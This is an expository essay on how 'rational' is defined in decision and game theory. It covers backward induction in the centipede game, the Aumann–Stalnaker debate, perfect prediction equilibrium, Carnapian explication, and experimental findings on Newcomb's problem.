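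B's best move depends on which of these explanations he accepts. If A only has doubts about him, she will still take 4 rather than 3 at the end, so he should stop. But if A makes mistakes, she may make another and pick (3,6). Let *d* be the probability B assigns to that mistake. Passing is then worth 3(1 − *d*) + 6*d*, or 3 + 3*d*, and stopping is worth 4, so B should pass if *d* is above 1/3. A could exploit his uncertainty about her. If a pass made B think that she picks endings by tossing a coin, he would pass as well, and she could take 4 dollars.

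### Aumann's theorem and Stalnaker's

The game theorist Robert Aumann ruled out such doubts by assuming that the players' rationality is common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on (Apt and Simon, 2022, *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*). In *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995), he proved that under this assumption, players reach the outcome of backward induction in any game where they see every move.

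The theorem uses a demanding notion of rationality, called substantive rationality. A strategy specifies what a player would do at every point where it could be her turn, even points that her own earlier moves keep the game from reaching. For example, A's strategy could be to stop at once, but to pick (4,3) if she ever got to the end. A player is rational at a point if she does not know of another strategy that would give her more from that point on. She is substantively rational if she is rational at every point where it could be her turn, including points that she knows the game will not reach.

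These definitions turn the steps of backward induction into a proof. A is rational at the end, so her strategy there is to pick (4,3). B knows that she is rational there, so he knows that passing would bring him 3, and his strategy is to stop. A knows that B is rational and that he knows she is rational at the end, so she knows that he would stop, and she stops first. Longer games require more layers of knowledge about knowledge, and common knowledge includes all of them.

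At a round table in 1998, Aumann stated this theorem, and the philosopher Robert Stalnaker then said that common knowledge of substantive rationality does not imply backward induction. Both could prove their claims, and they appeared to be using the same definitions. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern describes the exchange in the notice for a talk, *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction*.

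### How Halpern reconciled the theorems

Halpern (2000) traces the disagreement to one sentence in the definition of substantive rationality: if the player were to reach this point, he would be rational there. People can read this sentence differently. Suppose that A will stop at once, that her strategy is to pick (4,3) if the game reaches the end, and that B's strategy is to pass if he gets a turn. B will not get a turn, so we have to ask whether he would be rational if he did.

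On Aumann's reading, we judge B's strategy by what B actually knows. B knows that A would pick (4,3), so he knows that passing would get him 3 when he could have 4. His strategy is therefore irrational.

On Stalnaker's reading, we first imagine the situation most like the actual one in which A passes, and we judge B by what he would believe there. In Halpern's model, this closest situation has to meet three conditions:

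- The game reaches the point in question.
- If the game actually reaches that point, the closest situation is the actual one.
- The players' strategies from that point on are the same as they actually are.

The third condition keeps A's strategy the same, so she would still pick (4,3), but it allows B's beliefs about her strategy to change. A has just surprised him, and he may now think it possible that she would pick (3,6). If so, he does not know that stopping would give him a higher payoff, and his strategy of passing counts as rational.

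A's decision to stop can also be rational. If she knew that B would pass, she would pass too and collect 4 dollars. But she may think he might stop and leave her with 1 dollar. All of this can be common knowledge, so Stalnaker's reading allows B a strategy that backward induction rules out.

The game still ends at (2,1) on both readings, because in this model a surprise can change B's beliefs only in an imagined situation. If A really passed, the closest situation would be the actual one, and B would judge his options by what he actually knows. He would know that A would pick (4,3), so he would stop. A would know this too and would have done better to stop first.

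With other payoffs, the two readings lead to different outcomes. Pacuit and Roy keep the same moves, but the payoffs are now (2,2) if A stops and (1,1) if B stops, and A's last choice is between (0,0) and (3,3). By backward induction, A picks (3,3) at the end, so B passes, so A passes, and each player gets 3 dollars. On Stalnaker's reading, the game can end at (2,2) instead, even though the players' rationality is common knowledge and both know all along that A would pick (3,3) if she reached the end. If A passed, B would then think that she might pick (0,0), so he would stop and take 1 dollar. A knows this, so she stops at once and each player gets 2 dollars.

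Halpern then adds a fourth condition, which limits how a surprise can change a player's beliefs. If B would think some later play possible after A surprised him, he must already think it possible now. In our game B knows that A would pick (4,3), so her passing can't lead him to suspect that she would pick (3,6). He would therefore stop, as on Aumann's reading. Halpern proved that with all four conditions, common knowledge of substantive rationality implies backward induction in every game of this kind in which the payoffs are all different. The fourth condition stops a surprise from adding possibilities but still lets it rule them out. Aumann's framework allows neither, but Halpern notes that the theorem does not need such a strict limit.

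### Rationality only where the game goes

Much of the criticism of Aumann's theorem concerned rationality at points the game never reaches. In *On the Centipede Game*, Aumann (1998) answers it with a proof that uses a weaker assumption, material rationality, which requires players to be rational only at points the game reaches. He considers how far the game could go if material rationality were common knowledge.

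1. Suppose it could reach A's last choice. A would pick (4,3) there, and B would know this when he passed. He would have taken 3 dollars when he knew he could have 4, so he would not be rational.
2. So B's turn is the furthest the game could go, and he would stop there. But A would know this when she passed, and she would have taken 1 dollar when she could have 2.
3. So the game ends at A's first move.

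This proof does not cover what a rational player would do at a point the game does not reach. Aumann says it works for centipede games in particular, and that common knowledge of material rationality does not lead to backward induction in every game.

The proof also depends on when we assess what a player knows. Aumann shows this with a three-state example that applies to our game without changes.

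| State | A's strategy | B's strategy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass, then pick (4,3) | Pass | (4,3) |
| 2 | Stop, but pick (3,6) at the end | Pass | (2,1) |
| 3 | Stop, but pick (3,6) at the end | Stop | (2,1) |

Before the game, A can tell whether the state is 1, but she cannot tell 2 from 3. B can tell whether it is 3, but he cannot tell 1 from 2. In state 1, B passes and gets 3 dollars, although he could have stopped and taken 4. Before the game, he did not know stopping would be better, because in state 2 passing would have led to (3,6) if his turn had come. But as soon as A passes, B can work out that the state is 1 and that stopping pays more.

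In Aumann's proof, players are judged by what they know when they choose, so B is irrational in state 1. If we judge them instead by what they know before the game, both players are materially rational in all three states, this is common knowledge, and the game can end at (4,3). Aumann considers this a quirk of the second definition and a reason to prefer the first. His reason is convincing, since B passes in state 1 knowing that it will lose him a dollar. But this seemingly minor difference in timing changes the outcome, so anyone who uses the theorem has to check which definition of rationality it assumes.

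### Players who expect others to predict them correctly

Backward induction and all the definitions so far let B treat A's pass as settled when he decides. Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2015), in *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, define a rational player who does not treat it as settled. They begin with Newcomb's problem and argue that one-boxers and two-boxers are both rational, but under different assumptions. A two-boxer holds the forecast fixed while she compares her options, whereas a one-boxer believes the forecast is correct and would also have been correct if she had chosen differently.

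Fourny and colleagues study games in which every player reasons like a one-boxer and this is common knowledge. Such a player believes that if she were to make a certain move, the others would have foreseen it and acted accordingly, though she does not believe that she can change the past. Fourny and colleagues compare her to a firm in an existing economic model that sets its output knowing that a rival will react to it, except that in their games the reaction comes before the move.

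To find the solution, they strike out every outcome that could not happen if all the players knew about it in advance. The procedure starts at the first move and uses two principles:

- Suppose that one of a player's moves would lead only to outcomes that she prefers to some outcome elsewhere in the game. If she foresaw that other outcome, she would make this move and prevent it. Strike it out.
- Suppose that every remaining outcome after one of her moves is better for her than every remaining outcome after her other moves. Then she makes that move. Strike out all the outcomes that would follow the others.

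In our game, the procedure takes four steps:

1. At her first move, A considers (1,4), which gives her 1 dollar. If she foresaw it, she would stop and take 2, so we strike out (1,4).
2. Passing can now lead only to (4,3) or (3,6), which give her 4 dollars or 3. Both are better than 2, so she passes, and we strike out (2,1).
3. B could stop only at (1,4), which we have already struck out, so he passes.
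4. A prefers 4 dollars to 3, so she picks (4,3).

This solution departs from backward induction at step 3. B has his turn, and if he stops he will get 4 dollars instead of 3. But he reasons that if he were to stop, A would have foreseen it and stopped first, so B would not be having a turn. He concludes that a rational player in his position cannot choose to stop. Under the usual definition, (4,3) would not be an equilibrium, because B can gain by changing his move while A's moves stay the same.

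The paper proves that every finite game has exactly one such solution, provided that players see all earlier moves, nothing depends on chance and no player is indifferent between two outcomes. We can see why by eliminating outcomes one at a time. As long as outcomes remain after more than one of a player's moves, we can strike out the worst remaining outcome for her, because some other move leaves only better outcomes. We continue until only one move has any outcomes left, and she makes that move. We then do the same for the next player, and so on until a single outcome remains.

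Fourny and colleagues also prove that the solution is Pareto optimal, which means that no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off. This follows from the same procedure, because each outcome we struck out was the worst one then left for some player, who therefore prefers the outcome that survived. Backward induction does not guarantee Pareto optimality, since in our game it leads to (2,1).

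Fourny and colleagues point out that the solution is not always better for both players than the result of backward induction. If we change (2,1) to (2,5) in our game, A still stops at once under backward induction, and B now gets 5 dollars. The new procedure still leads to (4,3), because A's payoffs are the same as before and B never has more than one outcome to consider. B gets 2 dollars less than under backward induction because A can count on him to pass.

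For the original payoffs, the definitions compare as follows.

| Definition of a rational player | What B would do if A passed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Substantively rational, with no new doubts after a surprise | Stop | (2,1) |
| Substantively rational, with new doubts allowed after a surprise | Stop or pass | (2,1) |
| Expects others to predict every choice correctly | Pass | (4,3) |

### The arguments over which definition is right

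Each theorem holds for the players it describes, so people can disagree about this game without finding a mistake in any of the proofs. The dispute is over which of these players we should call rational, and most of the arguments concern what B should think when A has just passed.

Fourny and colleagues quote Stalnaker's complaint that Aumann's argument "conflates epistemic and causal independence". A's first move does not cause her to choose badly at the end, but it may be evidence that she will. In Newcomb's problem, too, a choice can be evidence about something it does not cause. *Backwards induction in the centipede game* similarly calls it doubtful that a player's past irrationality never affects how she plays now.

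Defenders of backward induction can reply that B needs to know very little about A. Balkenborg and Winter (1994), in *A Necessary and Sufficient Epistemic Condition for Playing Backward Induction*, found that the weakest condition that leads to it within Aumann's framework is that each player knows the others will be rational at later points. Players need not know that the others were rational at earlier ones. So B can believe that A blundered when she passed and still stop, as long as he knows that she will take 4 dollars rather than 3. Holding both beliefs is plausible in our game, because A's first move required her to predict B, while her last only requires her to compare two numbers. It is much less plausible over 100 moves, because a player who has seen dozens of supposed blunders has good reason to expect another.

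Another defence allows B to change his beliefs but has him keep believing that A is rational for as long as he can. Pacuit and Roy define a strong belief as one that a person holds until new information contradicts it. In 2012 they wrote that, on the dominant view, rationality and common strong belief in rationality imply backward induction. In our game, A's pass does not contradict B's belief that she is rational, because a rational A would pass if she expected him to pass. B can therefore go on believing that she will pick (4,3), so he stops. This is more realistic than assuming that no surprise could change his beliefs. But it requires him to prefer the explanation that A misjudged him to the explanation that she made a mistake, and it is not obvious that a rational person must always do so.

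Ken Binmore, a long-standing critic of backward induction, thinks the formal work has mostly answered the wrong question. In *Backward Induction and Common Knowledge*, he says that theorists seldom analyse their models incorrectly, and that the issue is whether they have chosen the right model. In his view, a rational player keeps to a course of action because of what would happen if she left it. Others would take a departure from rational play as evidence of irrationality, so a model of a rational player has to cover irrational behaviour too. He objects that Aumann claims to say nothing about what players would do after such a departure. Without that information, he argues, we cannot tell whether A was clever to stop.

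In our game, A's choice depends on what B would do if A passed. If B would pass with probability *r*, then passing is worth 4*r* + (1 − *r*), or 1 + 3*r*, to A. When *r* is 1/3, this equals 2, her payoff from stopping, so she has no reason to prefer stopping to passing. Binmore describes a similar equilibrium in a three-move centipede game, where the first player always stops although passing would be equally rational. He argues that common knowledge of rationality gives us no reason to reject this equilibrium in favour of the one that backward induction selects.

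Aumann's 1998 proof partly answers Binmore. It shows that if it is common knowledge that the players are rational at the points the game reaches, A cannot think B would be likely to pass. If she did, she would pass herself, which the proof rules out. But this makes common knowledge of rationality a very strong assumption, and Aumann does not claim that it holds among real players or ought to. Binmore later argued, in *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2011), that Aumann's conclusion can be justified if we reinterpret "knowledge", which moves the dispute from the definition of "rational" to the definition of "knowledge".

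Fourny and colleagues think the trouble comes from holding the past fixed. Their players need no beliefs about what would happen at points the game does not reach, because the procedure follows a single path and everybody knows where it leads. The researchers also propose that their solution describes how people behave when they keep promises or trade without a contract. In one of their examples, Peter can refuse a deal with Mary, which leaves both with 0, or trust her. If he trusts her, she can keep her side of the deal, and they get 1 each, or cheat, and she gets 2 while he loses 1. Backward induction predicts that Peter refuses, while their procedure predicts that he trusts Mary and she keeps her side.

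People do make such deals, but this is weak evidence for the definition. Mary may keep her word because she cares about Peter or wants to trade with him again, but then the payoffs differ from those in the example. A causal theorist will also object that Mary can see that Peter has already trusted her. When she supposes that he would have refused if she were going to cheat, she imagines a case that contradicts what she has observed. The chooser who leaves 1,000 dollars behind in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem does the same. Whether someone accepts Mary's reasoning will probably depend on whether they think this chooser is rational, so the game gives neither side a new reason to change its mind.

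Fourny and colleagues do not claim that their players are the only rational ones. They cite the economist David Kreps, who sees no reason to reserve the word "rational" for one model when people behave differently in different situations, and who calls the practice "if not demonstrably silly, at least demonstrably misleading". They also cite Shiffrin and colleagues, who argued in 2009 that rationality is not a normative concept but a consensus among enough people whom others regard as experts. By that standard, backward induction would probably count as the rational approach, since Fourny and colleagues believe that most game theorists are two-boxers. They suggest that this is because game theorists learn to hold the other players' strategies fixed, the assumption that Fourny and colleagues ask them to reconsider.

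## How to turn the ordinary meaning of "rational" into a test

Critics of the experts' definition of "rational" usually think they have found a fault in it, for example that it makes an obviously foolish choice rational. If "rational" meant whatever enough experts agreed to call rational, these critics would be wrong until they had won most of the experts over. To check for such a fault, we have to compare an exact definition with an inexact word. Philosophers have developed two general methods for this. One is to replace the ordinary concept with a better one, and the other is to find whatever best fits the role the word plays.

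### Carnap's explication

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed the method of replacement in the 1940s and named it explication. Someone who explicates a concept replaces it with a more exact one that can do its work better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its article on Carnap, gives his four criteria for a good replacement:

- Similarity: people can use the new concept for many of the purposes for which they used the old one.
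- Exactness: clear rules govern its use, if possible within a logical or mathematical framework.
- Fruitfulness: it helps people to state general laws, prove theorems or connect the subject with established theories.
- Simplicity: no simpler concept meets the other criteria equally well.

Carnap uses the word "fish" as his example of a fruitful change in meaning. People once counted whales as fish, and zoologists stopped doing so. Their concept differs from the old one, but they can make far more true generalizations about the animals it covers.

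His own work on confirmation shows what exactness can achieve. When scientists say that some evidence E confirms a hypothesis H, they may mean either of two things:

- H is likely given E, so P(H | E) is above some threshold, such as 0.9.
- E adds to the support for H, so P(H | E) is greater than P(H).

Suppose 1 patient in 100 has a certain disease, and a positive test raises a patient's chance of having it to 20%. A positive result adds support to the diagnosis without making it likely. Carl Hempel showed that several plausible assumptions about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap found that some of these assumptions are about what is likely and others are about added support. Once we separate the two concepts, the absurd conclusion no longer follows.

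Before replacing a concept, a theorist has to specify which use of the word she wants to replace. The logician Alfred Tarski, for example, defined "true" as it applies to sentences, not as it is used in "a true friend". In Newcomb's problem, the relevant sense of "rational" is the one that describes choices, not numbers or temperaments.

In *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, Brun (2015) gives a detailed recipe for explication, which he sees as the redesign of a concept for theoretical purposes. Broadly, a theorist clarifies the old concept with examples, lists conditions for a replacement, introduces the new concept and checks whether it meets them. For example, a geologist might define one mineral as harder than another if it scratches the other and the other does not scratch it. One condition would be that diamond counts as harder than chalk. A definition that failed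 this condition would be useless, however exact it was. But the geologist can restrict the definition to minerals and leave out other senses of "hard", such as the difficulty of an exam.

Similarity and fruitfulness conflict, because people would learn little by adopting a new concept that matched the old one in every case. The zoologists' concept of a fish is useful largely because it differs from the everyday one. But a concept that differs too much is no longer a concept of the same thing. This danger is particularly great with "rational", because a theorist could defend almost any surprising verdict by claiming that her definition is fruitful. She should therefore decide how far a definition may depart from the ordinary meaning before she knows which verdicts that limit would allow.

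### Does an exact definition change the subject?

The philosopher Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that replacing a concept changes the subject instead of solving a typical philosophical problem. Suppose someone asks whether it would be rational to take both boxes, and a theorist tells her what an "X-agent", a newly defined kind of agent, would do. The theorist seems to have answered a different question.

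Carnap replied that many philosophical problems arise from the vagueness and ambiguity of ordinary words. Restating such a problem exactly may make it disappear, but in his view it was never a genuine problem. He also denied that ordinary language has any special authority, since people just happen to have grown up with it and could have grown up with a very different one. He added that exact languages developed so gradually that any line between them and ordinary language would be arbitrary.

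The example of confirmation supports Carnap, because separating the two concepts fully resolves Hempel's puzzle. Newcomb's problem is harder for him. A chooser can distinguish the act that causes her to have more money from the act that is better evidence of having more, but she still has to decide which to perform. She used the word "rational" to ask for advice, and she can't get it from two exact concepts until she has a reason to follow one of them.

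Eder (2021), in *Explicating the concept of epistemic rationality*, follows the philosopher W. V. Quine in requiring the new concept to have a certain minimum of similarity to the old one. Otherwise, the theorist has discarded the old concept and introduced an unrelated one, which is not explication.

Even within this limit, Carnap's approach doesn't yield a single correct replacement, only replacements that suit a given purpose more or less well. French (2015), in *Philosophy as Conceptual Engineering*, compares Carnap's work on induction to what Herbert Simon called satisficing, or accepting a good enough solution when the best one is out of reach. This attitude fits the view of the critic in the 2018 exchange, who denied that facts about rational agents go beyond what follows from a definition. But the similarity criterion supports the other side, because we can use it to reject a definition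 based on facts about the word it is meant to replace.

### Defining a word by its role

Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and David Lewis in the 1970s developed a method that stays closer to what a word already means. Lewis illustrated it with a detective who explains a murder to the people in a country house. The detective says that X, Y and Z committed it together, and describes what each did without naming anyone. The listeners can identify X by finding the person who did everything the story attributes to X.

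We can treat "rational" in the same way:

1. Collect the statements containing the word that people accept.
2. Replace the word with a blank wherever it occurs.
3. Look for something that makes all the statements true when it fills the blank. If nothing does, take whatever comes closest, provided that it comes close enough.

If T(*x*) stands for all the statements with *x* in the blank, then rationality is the *x* for which T(*x*) is true. Strawson would have less reason to object to this method, because the statements come from people who already use the word. But the method does not guarantee an answer. If two groups of three people fit the detective's story equally well, the story does not determine who X is.

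Miranda Vilchis compares Carnap's method with a related form of conceptual analysis defended by David Chalmers and Frank Jackson, and finds no clear distinction between the two steps of either method. In definition by role, too, it can be hard to separate describing the role from looking for what fills it. For example, a theorist who includes the dominance principle in her list has ruled out one-boxing before comparing any definitions.

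### The jobs that "rational" does

These statements are easier to collect if we know what people use the word "rational" for. Bermúdez distinguishes three uses of a theory of rationality: guiding action, assessing it, and explaining and predicting it. Suppose a woman with some savings asks an adviser what it would be rational to do with them. A year later, her brother complains that her choice was irrational. Her bank assumes that its savers are rational when it forecasts how many will move their money if interest rates fall.

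Bermúdez argues that no single decision theory can do all three jobs, because what suits a theory to one of them makes it less suitable for another. One difficulty is that in Savage's theorem, we construct an agent's utilities from her preferences. This may be enough for the bank, which can use the preferences savers have shown in the past. But the woman has not yet decided which investment she prefers, so she cannot get advice from utilities that depend on that preference.

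Another difficulty is how finely to describe outcomes. Many people's choices in Allais's lottery break Savage's sure-thing principle. We could explain why these people prefer a certain million to a gamble by describing the gamble's worst outcome as "nothing, after turning down a certain million", which may feel worse than just getting nothing. Their choices are then consistent. But if we redescribe outcomes whenever somebody seems inconsistent, we can never criticise anybody for inconsistency.

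Someone who wants a single theory could reply that prediction is a task for psychologists, and that a theory of rationality only has to guide and assess. This would make the theory less similar to the ordinary meaning of "rational", because people predict one another by assuming that they are rational. In the three-move game, for example, B can foresee A's last choice only if he assumes something about how she chooses. A theory limited to guidance and assessment would also still face the argument about outcomes, because an adviser who wants to respect how her client sees the outcomes may have to accept descriptions that a critic would reject.

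### A definition that succeeded

Turing's definition of computability, published in 1936, is probably the best example of an exact concept that captures an informal one. Mathematicians had long talked about calculating by a fixed method that needs no ingenuity, such as long division. Turing imagined a person calculating in this way on squared paper. She can tell apart only a finite number of symbols, see only a limited number of squares at once, and have only a finite number of relevant states of mind. Her next step depends only on her state of mind and the symbols she sees. Turing described simple machines that work within the same limits, and argued that these machines can calculate anything she can.

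This cannot be an ordinary mathematical proof, since one side of the comparison is informal. Logicians accepted the definition for several reasons:

- Turing's description of the person is convincing in itself. Gödel had doubted an earlier definition by Alonzo Church, but Turing's analysis satisfied him.
- Several definitions that look very different, including Church's, turn out to cover exactly the same functions.
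- Nobody has found a calculation that people agree is mechanical but that no Turing machine can do.
- The definition was immediately fruitful. Turing used it to show that no mechanical method can decide, for every statement of basic logic, whether it has a proof.

Decision theorists have something similar for everyday choices, where EDT, CDT and FDT agree, but not for Newcomb's problem. Many people also think each theory has a counterexample, such as the gum problem for EDT and Newcomb's problem for CDT. Decision theorists also have no accepted counterpart to Turing's description of the person with the paper. To describe a rational chooser in the same detail, they would have to specify what the chooser holds fixed when comparing her acts, which is the point in dispute.

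Calling a function computable describes what a method can do, but calling a choice rational usually also recommends or approves of it. Two people can therefore agree about everything an agent does and still disagree about whether to call the agent rational.

### Eder's conditions for rational belief

Eder's work on epistemic rationality, the rationality of beliefs rather than acts, is a closer precedent. Epistemologists still disagree about the concept after years of analysis. Evidentialists think a belief is rational if the person's evidence supports it, whereas reliabilists think it depends on whether the belief comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Eder takes this disagreement as a strong sign that the concept is not exact enough for its purpose, though she does not think inexact concepts cause all disagreement. She adds that people seldom use the concept outside philosophy.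 Strawson's objection is therefore less of a problem for her than for a decision theorist, because people do ask in ordinary life whether a choice is rational.

She proposes three minimal conditions of similarity:

- Truth-indicativity: something in the person's evidence or situation makes the proposition probable.
- Exclusivity: if it is rational for her to believe the proposition, it is not rational for her to believe its negation.
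- Normativity: if it is rational for her to believe the proposition, then believing it is, at least at first sight, good, required or permitted.

The conditions are loose enough for evidentialists and most reliabilists to accept. Eder thinks anyone who rejects them is talking about a different concept.

Carnap measured a concept's fruitfulness by the laws and theorems it helps to state, but this does not suit a concept that people use to approve or recommend. Eder substitutes two kinds of general statement: norms, which guide people in forming beliefs, and evaluations, which assess the beliefs they have. The distinction can remove some apparent conflicts. For example, "believe all truths and nothing else" seems to conflict with "believe what your evidence supports" whenever the evidence is misleading. The conflict disappears if we treat the first as an ideal for assessing beliefs and the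 second as a norm for forming them.

A norm can guide people only if they can follow it. Eder adopts John Pollock's view that people can follow a norm by having internalised it, as speakers follow rules of grammar that they may be unable to state. They need not apply the norm deliberately, since people cannot simply decide what to believe, but conforming to it by luck is not enough. They must also have direct access to whatever the norm depends on. Nobody has direct access to whether a process is reliable, so a reliabilist theory cannot guide the formation of beliefs. It can still be used to assess them, because an assessor may use facts that the believer lacks. The resulting view is pluralist, since different definitions can be adequate for different purposes.

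Normativity and the distinction between guiding and assessing carry over to choice, but exclusivity does not, because a shopper faced with two identical tins of soup can rationally take either. Gloria, the agent who knows exactly how each kind of chooser fares, could provide a standard for assessing choices, but someone who doesn't know the mechanism could not follow her rule. The distinction between guiding and assessing does not by itself reconcile one-boxers with two-boxers, because both sides are advising the person in front of the boxes.

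### The test, step by step

We can combine the two methods. We use the role statements, which are the accepted statements about what is rational, to judge how similar a definition is to the ordinary meaning of "rational", and we use the jobs to judge how fruitful the definition would be.

1. Write down the role statements, and note which job each belongs to. Surveys and experiments can correct a theorist's guesses about what people accept. The list can include clear verdicts, such as that insuring a house is often rational, but not a verdict that the rival definitions dispute.
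2. Mark the statements that a definition may give up, and explain why. This has to come before the next step, or a theorist may excuse whichever failures her favourite definition turns out to have.
3. Derive what the definition implies for each statement. This requires a full definition, including its supposition rule and problem class.
4. Record every failure and its kind. A definition may make a foolish choice rational, make a sensible choice irrational, or give no verdict at all.

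We can try the procedure on a deliberately bad definition, under which a rational agent always performs the act whose name comes first alphabetically.

| Role statement | Job | May a definition give it up? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| If an act is rational, that counts in its favour | Guiding, assessing | No | Fails: "burn the house" comes before "insure the house" |
| What is rational depends on what the chooser believes and wants | All three | No | Fails: only the names matter |
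| Renaming the acts does not change which is rational | Guiding, assessing | No | Fails: a new name can change the verdict |
| A person can follow the definition when she chooses | Guiding | Yes, if it is meant only for assessing | Passes |
| Knowing that someone is rational helps us predict her | Predicting | Yes, if it is not meant for predicting | Passes if we know the names |
| More options never leave a rational person worse off | Assessing | Yes, because people dispute it | Fails: a bad new option may come first |

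The definition is exact, simple and easy to follow, and it might even help predict what an agent built to obey it will do. These merits don't make up for failing statements that every definition of "rational" must satisfy. Counting passes and failures would be misleading, because a theorist could improve the score by adding statements that are easy to satisfy.

The reason for leaving out disputed verdicts comes from Yudkowsky's reply to Gibbard and Harper, who thought it absurd to leave the 1,000 dollars behind in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky answers that someone who judges every new theory by whether it matches her current theory's verdicts can never change her mind. Yet people do, for example when they read about a common bias and decide to stop trusting the feeling behind it. But a list without any verdicts would be too weak, because it would have no equivalent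 of the rule that diamond must be harder than chalk.

A theorist may also have to revise the list. Brun (2017) argues in *Conceptual re-engineering* that explication is closely related to Nelson Goodman's method of reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust general principles and particular judgements until they fit together. The theorist might find that two statements she marked as essential contradict each other, and would have to give up one of them. To compare the definitions fairly, she would then have to test every rival definition against the revised list.

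### How the test can become circular

People have to use their existing judgement to choose the role statements and apply them. If that judgement is faulty, the test may approve of the fault. Yudkowsky illustrates this with an imaginary agent called Abby, who chooses sensibly except when she has exactly four options. She then picks the one that comes first in alphabetical order. In one case, her options are:

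- Fifty percent chance of winning $1,000
- Ninety percent chance of winning $10,000
- Ten percent chance of winning $10
- Eight percent chance of winning $100

Abby takes the eight percent chance, which is worth 8 dollars on average, and turns down one worth 9,000 dollars. This is the only choice that feels sensible to her, and she explains it with a principle she calls alphabetical dominance. If her list of role statements included this principle, or her verdicts about sets of four options, a definition with the same fault would pass the test.

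But Abby also accepts that more options should not make a wise agent worse off. Without the ten percent chance of 10 dollars, she would have three options and would take the ninety percent chance of 10,000. Adding that nearly worthless option costs her almost 9,000 dollars on average, and she can see that something is wrong. The fault does not affect how she compares two ways of choosing, so she can work out that she would do better without the fault.

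The repair could still fail. If Abby compares four ways of choosing, she may again pick the first in alphabetical order, and so approve of her fault. Yudkowsky suggests offering her two or five instead. If she wonders whether four is the right number, someone can ask her to compare just two policies, one of considering two ways of choosing and one of considering four. Even then, she might agree that the other way of choosing gets better results and still feel it is irrational.

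An agent that always chooses alphabetically can't be repaired this way. It would prefer "alphabetical decision theory" to the causal and evidential theories because the name comes first. It would approve of its own rule however many alternatives it considered, and no argument about results would persuade it. Yudkowsky thinks its behaviour is too foreign to be an imperfect attempt at being rational, so he doesn't regard this as a disagreement about what is rational. Even calling it an agent, in his view, begs the question. He suggests proposing "Abby's decision theory" to it, since that name comes earlier in the alphabet. The agent might switch, and people could then reason with it, but he would consider the switch reprogramming rather than persuasion.

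The test therefore needs people who share enough of the role statements. One-boxers and two-boxers share many of them, so each side sees the other as more like Abby than like the alphabetical agent. Yudkowsky compares the causal theorist to Abby. Before the forecast, the causal theorist can see that it would be better to be a one-boxer, but once the predictor has acted, she thinks it is too late to change.

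Yudkowsky hopes to persuade the causal theorist with the principle that helped Abby, that a rational agent would not pay to have fewer options. A causal theorist would pay for this in Newcomb's problem, because she does better if she cannot take both boxes. But she can answer that the principle has exceptions. An army may gain by burning the bridge behind it, because an enemy who sees that the army cannot retreat may decide not to fight. Yudkowsky could reply that an army known to be resolute would not need to burn the bridge. Abby has no such reason to reject the principle, since nobody responds to the number of options she has.

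A statement that both sides accept may also conceal their disagreement. Yudkowsky imagines a black hole heading for the Earth. The transparent box holds a device with a 5% chance of deflecting it, and the opaque box is either empty or holds a device with a 99% chance. He asks whether a causal theorist would be tempted to do something "irrational" and take only the opaque box. Both sides can agree that nobody should have to be irrational to give the Earth its best chance. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, a one-boxer calculates that the Earth has about a 98% chance if she takes one box and about 6% if she takes both. A two-boxer holds the contents fixed. If both devices can be tried, she finds that taking both raises the chance from 99% to 99.05% when the opaque box is full, and from zero to 5% when it is empty. Each thinks her own definition passes because she used its supposition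 rule to calculate the Earth's chances.

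## What is known about how people use the word "rational"

Most research on Newcomb's problem concerns what people would do, which might differ from what they would call rational. Isaac Asimov, for example, said he would take both boxes to assert his free will and to snub the predictor, whom he identified with God, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). A causal theorist would also take both boxes, but for a different reason. Someone with Asimov's reason could still think that taking one box was the rational way to make money.

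### What the public would choose

Before Nozick introduced Newcomb's problem in 1969, he tried it on many friends and students. Almost all of them found the answer obvious, but they split almost evenly over what it was, and many thought the other half was "just being silly".

In most later counts, more people chose one box than two. After Martin Gardner discussed the problem in *Scientific American*, 652 readers sent in their choices, and 483 of them (74%) would have taken one box. These readers were not a random sample, and they had just read an argument for each side, as *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* points out. In 1979, MacCrimmon and Larsson ran a controlled study of 19 people, and 17 chose one box. Some of them may have thought their choice could influence the earlier forecast.

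Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, tried to rule this out with a story in which a computer program made the forecast from an existing database. Of 40 people, 26 still took one box. Shafir and Tversky attributed this to quasi-magical thinking, in which people act as if they could influence something even though they don't believe they can. They saw a similar pattern in the prisoner's dilemma, where many people violated Savage's sure-thing principle by competing when they knew the other player's choice, whichever it was, but cooperating when they didn't know it.

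A one-boxer can reject this diagnosis because it assumes that two-boxing is correct. An EDT agent could show the same pattern in the prisoner's dilemma without magical thinking. If she doesn't know the other player's move, she may treat her own choice as evidence about it and cooperate. Once she knows the move, her choice is no longer evidence about it, so she competes.

*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* also reports two new experiments. Participants imagined a game-show host offering them $1,000. Before the show, a machine that had made 2 million predictions without an error had predicted whether they would refuse the offer. If it predicted that they would, it had put $1 million in their bank account. Refusing is equivalent to taking one box. In the first experiment, 84 of 99 people (85%) refused. In the second, 31 of 92 (34%) did.

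For the second experiment, the researchers added a sentence explaining that the machine collected information about contestants before they arrived, and recruited people through a different website. They also asked four questions about the payoffs instead of two, to cover wrong forecasts as well as correct ones. They think people tend to treat a very strong correlation as a causal link without noticing, and that thinking about wrong forecasts prevents this. They suspect the questions mattered more than the added sentence, because most of Shafir and Tversky's participants took one box despite having similar information.

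But the experiments cannot separate the effects of the three changes. A one-boxer could say that the new questions steered people towards two-boxing by drawing attention to outcomes that almost never happen. The researchers also excluded about 71% of the people they recruited for each experiment, for ignoring instructions or getting comprehension questions wrong. The second group had more questions to get right, so the people who remained in it may have differed from those who remained in the first.

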